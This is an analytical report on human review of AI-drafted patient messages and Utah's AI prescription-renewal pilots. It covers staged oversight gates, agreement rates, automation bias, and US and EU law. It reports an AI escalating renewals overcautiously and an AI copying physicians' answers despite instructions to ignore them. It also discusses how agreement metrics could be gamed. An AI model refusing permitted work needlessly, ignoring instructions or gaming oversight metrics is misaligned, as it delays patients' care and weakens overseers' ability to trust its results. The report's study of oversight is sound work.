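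A checklist that adds 30 seconds to each of 40 drafts a day would take 20 minutes. If only ten of the messages mention a symptom, using the checklist just for those would take five minutes. The bigger risk is that reviewers start ticking the boxes without thinking. The clinic could ask reviewers to answer the second question by typing a few words, such as "possible clot", which is harder to do without thinking than ticking a box. Having an AI fill in the checklist would save time, but AI judges are unreliable at noticing what is missing.

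### Judging the message before seeing the draft

A reviewer who decides what a message needs before reading the AI's draft should be less likely to adopt the AI's view. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2026) tested a similar idea with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two analyses.

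Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85% and those who judged the case first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better, whereas anchoring would be expected to make it do worse. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or about a minute and a half longer when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

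Judging first is meant to protect reviewers when the AI is wrong, but these results don't show whether it does, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. The AI alone scored 87% on these cases and physicians without it scored 75%, so being influenced by the AI usually helped. The physicians in the CORA study all committed to an answer first and still gave up some right answers when CORA was wrong, so committing first doesn't prevent anchoring, though it may reduce it.

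The trial also found that the AI could anchor on the physician's answers, and an AI that copies the reviewer's view is of little use as a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI did this even though the researchers had told it to ignore the physician's answers.

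A much quicker version could work for an inbox. The software would draft a reply as soon as the message arrived, without input from the nurse, and keep it hidden until the nurse had read the message and chosen "routine reply", "needs more information" or "call today". If choosing took five seconds a message, this would add less than four minutes to a day of 40 messages.

The software could also warn the nurse when her choice conflicts with the draft. If she chose "call today" for Ellen, it could point out that the draft recommends stretching. But if she had read only the question about the tablets and chose "routine reply", her choice would match the draft and no warning would appear.

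## Reducing review in stages: Utah's prescription renewal pilots

Hospitals that use AI drafts do not appear to have published any rule for when staff could stop checking them. Utah has published such rules for a different task, renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. For now, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, they will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and later only a sample. Legion Health has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs and must reach published pass marks before each reduction in review.

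This approach suits renewals better than portal messages because the AI makes one decision that a physician can endorse or reject. Utah can calculate an agreement rate, the percentage of AI decisions that a reviewing clinician endorses, and use it to help decide how much human review to keep. A hospital that wanted to send some AI replies unchecked could copy the stages, but it would first have to define agreement for replies that are only partly correct, such as one that gives Ellen the right advice about her tablets but the wrong advice about her calf.

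### How the AI handles a renewal

Suppose Ellen lives in Utah and her prescription for lisinopril, which is on Doctronic's list, runs out after a few months. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), she would prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. Software would then compare the label with her records in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If those records showed a newer prescription at a different dose, a physician would take over.

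Otherwise the AI would ask Ellen why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the usual lab tests. It would also check her allergies and look for interactions with her other medicines. It would then either recommend a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or pass the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Ellen could ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who had doubts about the renewal could send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

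Legion accepts a narrower group of patients. They must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Its AI also stops the renewal process for dangers such as suicidality and mania.

### The three phases

The table compares the two renewal pilots with the rules for Utah's newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI can also diagnose a condition and start treatment. One of these, Nolla Health's, covers mild acne. The rules for the newer pilots and the changes to Doctronic's pilot come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Legion's pass marks come from the Utah Department of Commerce.

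| | Doctronic | Legion | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | First 250 patients as signed; now 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Condition for moving on | State approval; agreement rate measured, but the contract has no pass mark | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
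| Review of cases afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Condition for moving on | No pass mark in the contract | Agreement above 99% | No figure published |
| Review of samples | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

In the second phase, the patient may already have the tablets at home before a physician reviews the renewal. This delay often does little harm, because the patient was already taking the drug. It matters more when something has changed, such as when a patient on lisinopril has become pregnant, because the drug can harm the fetus. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for the later review, though state officials have written that it must happen soon after the AI issues the prescription.

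Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

To pass the first test, Legion needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its decisions on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. The second test requires more than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 250 decisions and kept disagreeing at the same rate, they would disagree with 16 of the next 1,000, and Legion would fail the second test.

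The care pathway pilots have a lower pass mark for a riskier job, since starting a treatment usually requires more judgement than continuing one. But unlike Legion's published terms, they also require that the AI not miss any hard stops. An AI could miss one pregnancy in 250 cases and still have an agreement rate of 99.6%. After a severe adverse event, the pilots pause the AI's independent decisions and return every case to a physician.

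### What the 250 counts

Published descriptions of Doctronic's first gate disagree. Healthesystems gives it as the first 250 patients, which matches Doctronic's October 2025 agreement with the state. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state has since changed the rule from 250 filled prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, and each group now advances separately. Moving to the second phase still requires the office's approval.

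Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 patients could easily produce several hundred prescriptions.

The change from one total to a separate count for each drug group probably matters more for safety. Under the old rule, the first 250 prescriptions could have been mostly statins and blood-pressure tablets. The AI could then have started renewing blood thinners without prior review, even if physicians had checked hardly any of its decisions about them. If the new groups match the roughly nine classes in Doctronic's drug list, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 filled prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase.

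A class can still combine drugs with very different risks. Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a strong blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If most of the 250 prescriptions in that class were for aspirin, they would provide little evidence of how well the AI handles apixaban.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab tests. The physician who first reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

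A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases and sided with the AI in most of them, so at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the AI's recommendations. Physicians judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

These percentages have different denominators, so the table converts them to numbers out of 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests out of 1,000 |
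|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

In about 6.5% of all requests, the AI therefore recommended a renewal that the first physician did not approve, and it escalated another 8.7% needlessly. If it performed the same way in the second phase, about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing information.

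The same numbers give a rough measure of how well the AI recognises cases that need a person. The first physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than the AI had gathered. The AI escalated 193 of those, a sensitivity of 75%. If a recommended renewal counts as a mistake only when neither physician agreed with it, the sensitivity rises to 90%. This weakness is hard to see in the headline figure of 91% because most renewals are straightforward and all of them count as successes for the AI.

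Needless escalations can also harm patients. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the state's data sheet, notes that patients whose requests the AI escalated got a telehealth appointment with a person. If the wait is long, someone who has nearly run out of tablets may miss doses. State officials nevertheless welcomed overcaution in a new system and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

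Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. As with any escalation threshold, reducing needless escalations would probably also mean escalating fewer of the 193 cases that did need a physician. The agreement rate would then have to be measured again, because the old figure came from a more cautious version of the software.

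### Whether agreement was 91% or 97%

Both figures are correct, but whether the AI passes a gate could depend on which one the state uses. A pass mark of 95%, as in the care pathway pilots, would allow 12 disagreements in 250 recommendations. The AI would fail at 91% agreement, with about 22 disagreements, and pass at 97%, with about seven. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98%.

The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favors the AI. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician who also checked the 91% of cases where the first physician agreed would probably have objected to some of them.

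The first physician objected to the AI's recommendation in 9% of cases, and both physicians objected in 3%, so the first was alone in objecting in 6%. If the two were equally strict and judged independently of each other's opinions, the second would have been alone in objecting in roughly another 6%, and both would have approved only about 85% of the recommendations. The agreement rate could therefore be about 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether both physicians, one chosen in advance, or either of the two must agree with the AI.

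Utah requires two physicians to review each prescription in the first stage of the care pathway pilots, but its summary of the rules doesn't explain how to count cases where they disagree. With the figures from Doctronic's pilot, the result would be either ten points below the 95% pass mark or two points above it, depending only on how those cases are counted.

The agreement rate also depends on whether it includes escalations. If it covered every decision, Doctronic's AI would have matched the first physician in 848 of 1,000 cases, or about 85%, and a company under pressure to raise that rate could do so by escalating less. If it covered only recommended renewals, a company could raise it by escalating anything uncertain, which is safer for patients but leaves more work for physicians. Doctronic has to report the two rates separately, which makes either change easier to see. The state's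 summary of Legion's terms gives a single rate.

*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That fits the estimate above, in which the two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases and with the AI in 91%. It suggests that some disagreements reflect ordinary differences between doctors, and that requiring perfect agreement from the AI would be unfair.

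But if doctors differ this often, an agreement rate above 98% isn't necessarily good news. Legion might reach it because its patients are stable and its decisions are easier, or because reviewers tend to defer to the AI.

### Why agreement can't stand in for patient outcomes

Ellen might have grown used to feeling dizzy and not mention it to the AI. Her clinic's records might contain a low blood-pressure reading and a blood test showing declining kidney function, but the AI wouldn't see either in Surescripts, which mainly shows which drugs she has received. The AI could recommend renewing her lisinopril, and a physician who read only what the AI had gathered could reasonably agree. This would count as a success in the agreement rate, even though both had missed a reason to check the dose.

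In a memo on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' full records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists what those records could add, including lab results, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent hospital stays. The 97% figure measures how often physicians found a renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had collected, so it doesn't measure how often the full record would have changed their minds.

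The office argues that ordinary renewals often have the same problem. A covering clinician may approve a long queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply of many drugs without contacting the prescriber. These comparisons are fair, and they make it unreasonable to judge the AI against a doctor who studies every chart. They also make agreement between physicians and the AI a weaker test of safety, because a physician who reviews AI renewals as quickly as ordinary ones will probably miss the same things.

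The memo acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's service mainly covers. It still recommends against requiring record access, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Under its preferred option, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and would ask those who declined both to give a reason.

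The memo's case for this option depends partly on its claim that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring, so full records would improve safety only modestly. But the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and doctors normally monitor kidney function in patients on metformin and thyroid levels in patients on levothyroxine. The list also includes chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the memo itself proposes a blood test for patients taking it.

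For blood thinners such as apixaban, the memo proposes asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and sending any worrying answer to a physician. It also proposes a physician visit after about 90 days. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since done so. These changes followed concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards and advice from clinical experts. The problem with flecainide might never have shown up in a high agreement rate across common drugs, because few patients take it.

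#### Who does the agreeing

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions for the first results work with Doctronic, which wants to reduce their role and so has an interest in how strictly they review. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, and working with the company doesn't mean they were dishonest, but the state has good reason to check their judgements.

Automation bias could raise the agreement rate even if every reviewer were impartial. A physician who approved every recommendation without reading it would produce a rate of 100%. Utah uses this rate to decide whether it can reduce review, so inattentive review could make a reduction seem justified. The rate would be more informative if physicians decided on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't require this.

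The state's AI office has begun an independent review of the pilot that will include checking the data Doctronic reports. The findings will be more useful if the outside physicians can see the patients' full records as well as the AI's notes. Otherwise, they could confirm the agreement rate without learning whether the renewals were right.

#### What counts as harm

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether it involves a late cholesterol test or a missed pregnancy. Utah partly addresses this by having Doctronic rate the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. After about three months, no disagreement had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found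 possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

This is reassuring about the first phase, in which a physician could stop any renewal. It is weaker evidence about later phases, because some renewals that physicians held back might have caused harm if the AI had sent them to the pharmacy. The risk ratings also cover only cases where the AI and the physician disagreed, so they exclude any problem that both overlooked.

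To learn whether patients are better or worse off, the state would need to track outcomes such as whether they take their tablets, control their blood pressure or end up in hospital. The office has acknowledged that it lacks robust evidence of benefit and has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, after it has established safety. This order has some logic, because outcomes in the first phase depend on the physicians as well as the AI. But Utah will therefore decide whether to reduce review before it has much evidence about outcomes.

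Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to hospital with a serious bleed.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

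State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They added that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They invited the board to examine agreement rates and escalations as the data came in.

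The state's reply is convincing about the first phase, when suspension would have removed a service in which physicians made the final decision. It is less convincing about later phases, because the board mainly argued that renewals need a clinician, and the agreement is meant to test whether most renewals can be done without one. Data on how often reviewers agree with the AI also can't fully resolve the board's concern about patients who stay on the wrong treatment, because a reviewer may lack the information needed to see that the treatment is wrong.

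The board's account of renewals describes good practice better than everyday practice. If many clinics approve renewals with little review, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. This supports having the AI ask the questions, but a physician could still make the decision.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press, speaking for himself, that officials had in effect told the board it had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state has since set up a working group with the board to discuss current pilots and new proposals.

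The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It warned about automation bias and asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works less well for disadvantaged groups. Until such evidence exists, the College wants the board to oppose any move to renewals without a physician's prior approval.

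This is a demanding standard, and the pilot can't meet all of it in the first phase. While physicians still check every case, researchers could test whether the AI misses important problems, for example by comparing its decisions with patients' full records. Learning how safely it works alone would be much harder without letting it do so. The phase in which physicians review every case afterwards is a reasonable compromise for low-risk drugs if the review happens promptly and someone can reach the patient.

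Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design because it makes human review occasional instead of continuous. In the final phase, physicians would see as few as one renewal in 20. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month and physicians would have questioned 90 of them, a random 5% sample would contain, on average, only four or five of those 90.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", where a vendor may be able to change an AI tool substantially after a health system or state has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool received at first. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that its system is safe. Results for tablets that patients have taken for years wouldn't show that the AI can handle injectable drugs.

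Supporters of the pilot make a serious argument that delays harm patients. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. An AI that renews a drug in minutes could help patients who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment. However, patients could get much of this benefit even if a physician still had to approve each renewal, as long as the physician responded within a few hours. The case for removing that approval depends on how much time or money doing so saves, and the state has not yet published evidence on either.

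### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, Fierce Healthcare found that it was still in the first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. By late October, the state had introduced the separate gates for each medication group and removed two drugs, flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital, from Doctronic's list.

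In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. They include August AI's prescription renewals, Nolla's acne treatment and a physical therapy service for women after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's large health systems, have signed on to the programme. The state has also brought in outside evaluators to examine new proposals before approval, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

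Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a new state decision. By early December, Utah did not appear to have announced that decision, moved any of Doctronic's medication groups to the second phase, or released agreement figures newer than those from May. There were no public reports of a serious incident. Legion's agreement rate, which would show whether any company can meet the 98% threshold, does not appear to be public either.

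## Law, liability and what patients are told

A physician's approval helps determine how soon the AI can act alone in Utah's pilots, and a clinician's review determines whether a patient in California learns that AI wrote a message.

### California's notice and its exception

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat, and be given at the start and end of a phone call. Messages only about appointments or billing don't need one. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed these requirements as existing law in August.

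Neither requirement applies if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". AB 3030 doesn't define "reviewed", set a minimum time or require the provider to open the patient's chart. If Ellen lived in California, a nurse who spotted the bad advice about her calf and one who skimmed the draft and sent it would both meet the condition, so Ellen would see no notice either way.

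Under California's AB 3030, the reviewer must hold a licence or certificate under the state's health professions law, so a nurse qualifies but a receptionist doesn't. The law doesn't state when the review must happen. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024), takes it to mean before the message is sent. That interpretation makes sense because the notice has to be in the message when it arrives. A Californian health system whose clinicians read a sample of chatbot conversations the next day would therefore need to show the notice to every patient.

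Legislators added the exception while the bill was under debate, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill. There is a reasonable case for it, because patients might stop reading the notice if it appeared on every reply that began as an AI draft, even those a doctor had mostly rewritten. The exception also gives clinics a reason to keep paying someone to check the drafts.

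But the exception applies whether the reviewer glances at the draft or checks it carefully. It also removes the instructions for contacting a person, and those instructions could help a patient whose reviewer missed something. Ellen might phone the clinic if she knew that software had suggested stretching and saw a number to call. California could continue to exempt reviewed replies from the notice but require contact instructions on every AI-drafted reply.

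### How patients respond to being told

The notice seems to make patients think only slightly less of a reply, though a clinic might want to avoid the notice because it expects this reaction. Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University surveyed 1,455 members of their health system's patient advisory committee in late 2023. Participants read sample replies, some written by AI and some by clinicians, to patient messages of varying seriousness. The researchers varied what they told participants about who wrote each reply.

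Participants were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the clinicians' on a five-point scale. Disclosing AI's involvement lowered satisfaction by roughly 0.1 points. More than three-quarters of participants were satisfied regardless of what was disclosed.

The participants were volunteers reading about invented patients. People may feel differently about a reply to their own question, especially if they expected to hear from a doctor they know. Still, the results give clinics little reason to hide AI's role.

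Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, though. Ellen might be pleased with a warm, detailed reply advising her to stretch, since she has no way of knowing that it should have included a question about breathlessness. A notice can make a patient more cautious, but it doesn't show her what is missing from the reply. A footer like Ochsner's, stating that the patient's clinician edited and approved the text, could even make her less cautious when the clinician had only skimmed it.

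### The FDA and independent review

AB 3030 regulates the message. The FDA regulates some of the software that writes it, but since 2016 American law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding. It explains the four conditions that software must meet to qualify for the exclusion:

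1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

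To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain what information the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing data. For Ellen's draft, a note beside the text could state that the AI had not seen her medication list or older visit notes. A nurse who read it would have good reason to open the chart before approving ibuprofen.

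The FDA bases its reading of the fourth condition partly on automation bias. Its definition of the bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse misses a clot that the draft doesn't mention. The agency expects the bias to be worse when a decision is urgent, so it doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026) told developers in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency used to count under the third condition as well. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions count as urgent. A sore calf that needs a check the same day might or might not qualify.

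None of the FDA's examples is a tool that drafts replies to patients. The closest may be software that gathers care instructions to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. The FDA doesn't treat that software as a device. Ellen's draft goes further by recommending one treatment and giving the nurse no alternatives. The FDA normally counts a single specific recommendation as failing the third condition. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but ibuprofen was not appropriate for Ellen.

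Sorting software may be more likely than drafting software to count as a medical device. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a clinician. A filter that flags messages describing stroke symptoms does something similar.

The fourth condition is weak because it concerns only what the software makes possible. A vendor could meet it by supplying clear reasons and sources that reviewers never open. Sources can also mislead people who do open them. In the CORA study, physicians gave up most of their right answers when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

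#### Software that addresses patients

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA says software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about their care meets the definition of a device. A chatbot that told Ellen to take ibuprofen could therefore be a device, while software that wrote the same sentence for a nurse to approve might not be.

Software that counts as a device doesn't always need FDA clearance, because the agency has separate policies under which it chooses not to regulate many low-risk health apps. The 2026 guidance refers developers of patient software to those policies, and Covington notes that the guidance otherwise covers only tools for professionals. Makers of health chatbots therefore get much less specific advice than makers of tools for doctors, even though patients read a chatbot's answers before any clinician does.

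### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this rule. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

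The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't bind anyone yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

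The list of sensitive uses includes sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, but not ordinary message drafting. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include in the emergency category a chatbot that judges how urgent a person's mental health crisis is, but not software for scheduling medical appointments. A clinic's inbox filter falls between these examples, and it is unclear whether it would count as emergency triage.

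A drafting tool could also be high-risk as a medical device. The European Commission sets two conditions: EU product law must cover the tool, and that law must require an outside body to assess it. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that nearly all medical devices above the lowest risk class need such an assessment. Software that recommends a treatment for Ellen's calf might qualify, while software that only makes a nurse's own reply friendlier probably wouldn't. Much depends on the purpose the developer states in its instructions and marketing.

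Under the draft guidelines, a developer can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check the output. The table compares this with the two American rules.

| Rule | What a clinician's review changes | What the rule requires of the review |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Removes the AI notice and contact instructions | A licensed or certified provider must have "read and reviewed" the message |
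| FDA guidance | Can help keep the software outside the device rules | The software must let the clinician check the basis for its advice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Doesn't lower the risk class, because oversight is itself a requirement | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and be aware of automation bias |

Article 14 is the strictest of the three, but the Pakistani trial suggests that awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can add an on-screen warning, but the hospital decides how many drafts a nurse has to review.

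Another part of the Act affects patients sooner. Since August 2026, it has required developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This requirement applies more clearly to a conversation with a health chatbot than to a reply that a nurse has approved and sent.

### Who is liable for a harmful draft

Suppose the nurse approves the draft advice for Ellen, Ellen stretches her leg for two days, and the clot travels to her lungs. In the United States, she could sue the nurse, the clinic and the company that made the software.

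To win a claim against the nurse, Ellen would have to prove that the nurse was less careful than a reasonable nurse would have been, and that this caused Ellen's injury. Saying that AI wrote the reply would be a weak defence, because the nurse chose to send it. The harder question is how carefully a reasonable nurse checks a draft. Courts give a lot of weight to normal professional practice, so if most nurses spend 20 seconds on a draft, the defence could argue that 20 seconds is reasonable. Ellen's lawyers could answer that her message mentioned a sore calf and a long flight, and that any nurse who read it properly should have thought of a clot.

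**The clinic.** An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the clinic or its insurer would probably pay most of any damages. Ellen could also argue that the clinic was careless, for example by giving reviewers too many drafts or by continuing to use a tool that it knew often missed urgent symptoms. If the clinic's logs showed that the nurse had the message open for eight seconds, that would hurt her defence, but if everyone on her shift worked at that speed, the logs would also support Ellen's claim against the clinic.

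A claim against the software company is likely to be the hardest to win. The company can argue that it supplied a draft for a professional to check and that the professional was responsible for the final reply. American courts have also often been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes it harder to use the law on defective products. The company's contract with the clinic may require clinicians to check every draft. That doesn't normally bind Ellen, but it can determine whether the clinic recovers any of its money from the company.

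European patients may find it easier to sue the company. An EU directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one too hard to prove. The company could still argue that its draft was safe when used as intended, with a clinician checking it.

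Utah's pilots changed only professional discipline, which is separate from liability to patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Legion's agreement also waives some licensing enforcement, but the Utah Department of Commerce states that it does not affect an injured patient's legal remedies. If the pilots reach the stage where no physician approves a renewal beforehand, an injured patient would have no reviewer to blame and would be more likely to sue the company.

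### Whether blame makes reviewers careful

One objection to relying on a clinician's signature is that it puts the blame on the person least able to find the error. Ellen's nurse didn't choose the software, doesn't know which parts of the chart it received and can't reduce the number of messages waiting. If the AI never received the note about Ellen's earlier clot, the vendor or the clinic could fix that for every patient, while the nurse could correct it only for Ellen, and only by opening her chart.

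The financial part of the objection is somewhat overstated, because the employer usually pays. But the nurse could still lose her job or face a complaint to her licensing board, and neither would happen to the people who decided what information the software could access.

The case for holding reviewers responsible is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their mistakes. Some experimental support comes from a simulated flying task in which Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Being accountable for other things, such as response speed, didn't have the same benefit.

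In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, however, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, although those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Nurses and doctors may be more like the pilots, since they already have a licence to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make them much more careful.

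Fear of blame can also lead to unnecessary referrals. A nurse who worries about being sued might tell every patient with a sore leg to go to the emergency department. This would protect her, but many of those patients wouldn't need to go.

Holding a reviewer responsible also can't make her notice something she has no time or information to find. Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls would be fairer and probably safer. The nurse should answer for sending a reply that ignored a symptom in the message in front of her. The clinic should answer for how much time she had, and the vendor for whether it told her what the AI hadn't seen. The student experiment also suggests that clinics should be careful about what they measure. A clinic that judges reviewers by how many messages they clear in an hour makes them accountable for speed, whatever checking its policy requires.

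## Auditing a review queue

A clinic's software can easily record how fast reviewers work and how much of each draft they change, but it can't count the harmful errors they miss, because nobody has labelled them. To estimate that number, the clinic has to re-examine a sample of reviewed drafts, or plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it can show | What it can hide |
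|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | How far drafts differ from what staff want to send | Whether the edits made replies safer |
| Share sent unchanged | How often staff accept a whole draft | Whether the draft was good or the reviewer didn't read it |
| Seconds per review | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the text | What reviewers did with the time, and checks they made elsewhere |
| Agreement rate | How often reviewers accept the AI's decisions | Errors that the AI and the reviewer both missed |
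| Harmful errors in sent messages | How often patients receive dangerous advice | Errors the auditor also misses, and rare errors in a small sample |
| Delay for urgent messages | How quickly staff reach the messages they know are urgent | Urgent messages that nobody recognised |
| Later emergency visits | Patients who got worse after a reply | Visits to other hospitals, and visits that followed good advice |

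In the g-AMIE trial by Vedadi and colleagues, frequent edits brought no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, so a high edit rate may not indicate careful review. Editing can also add errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. When they told the AI how to revise a draft instead of changing the text themselves, they saved effort but introduced mistakes. Auditors therefore need to read the message the patient received as well as the AI's draft.

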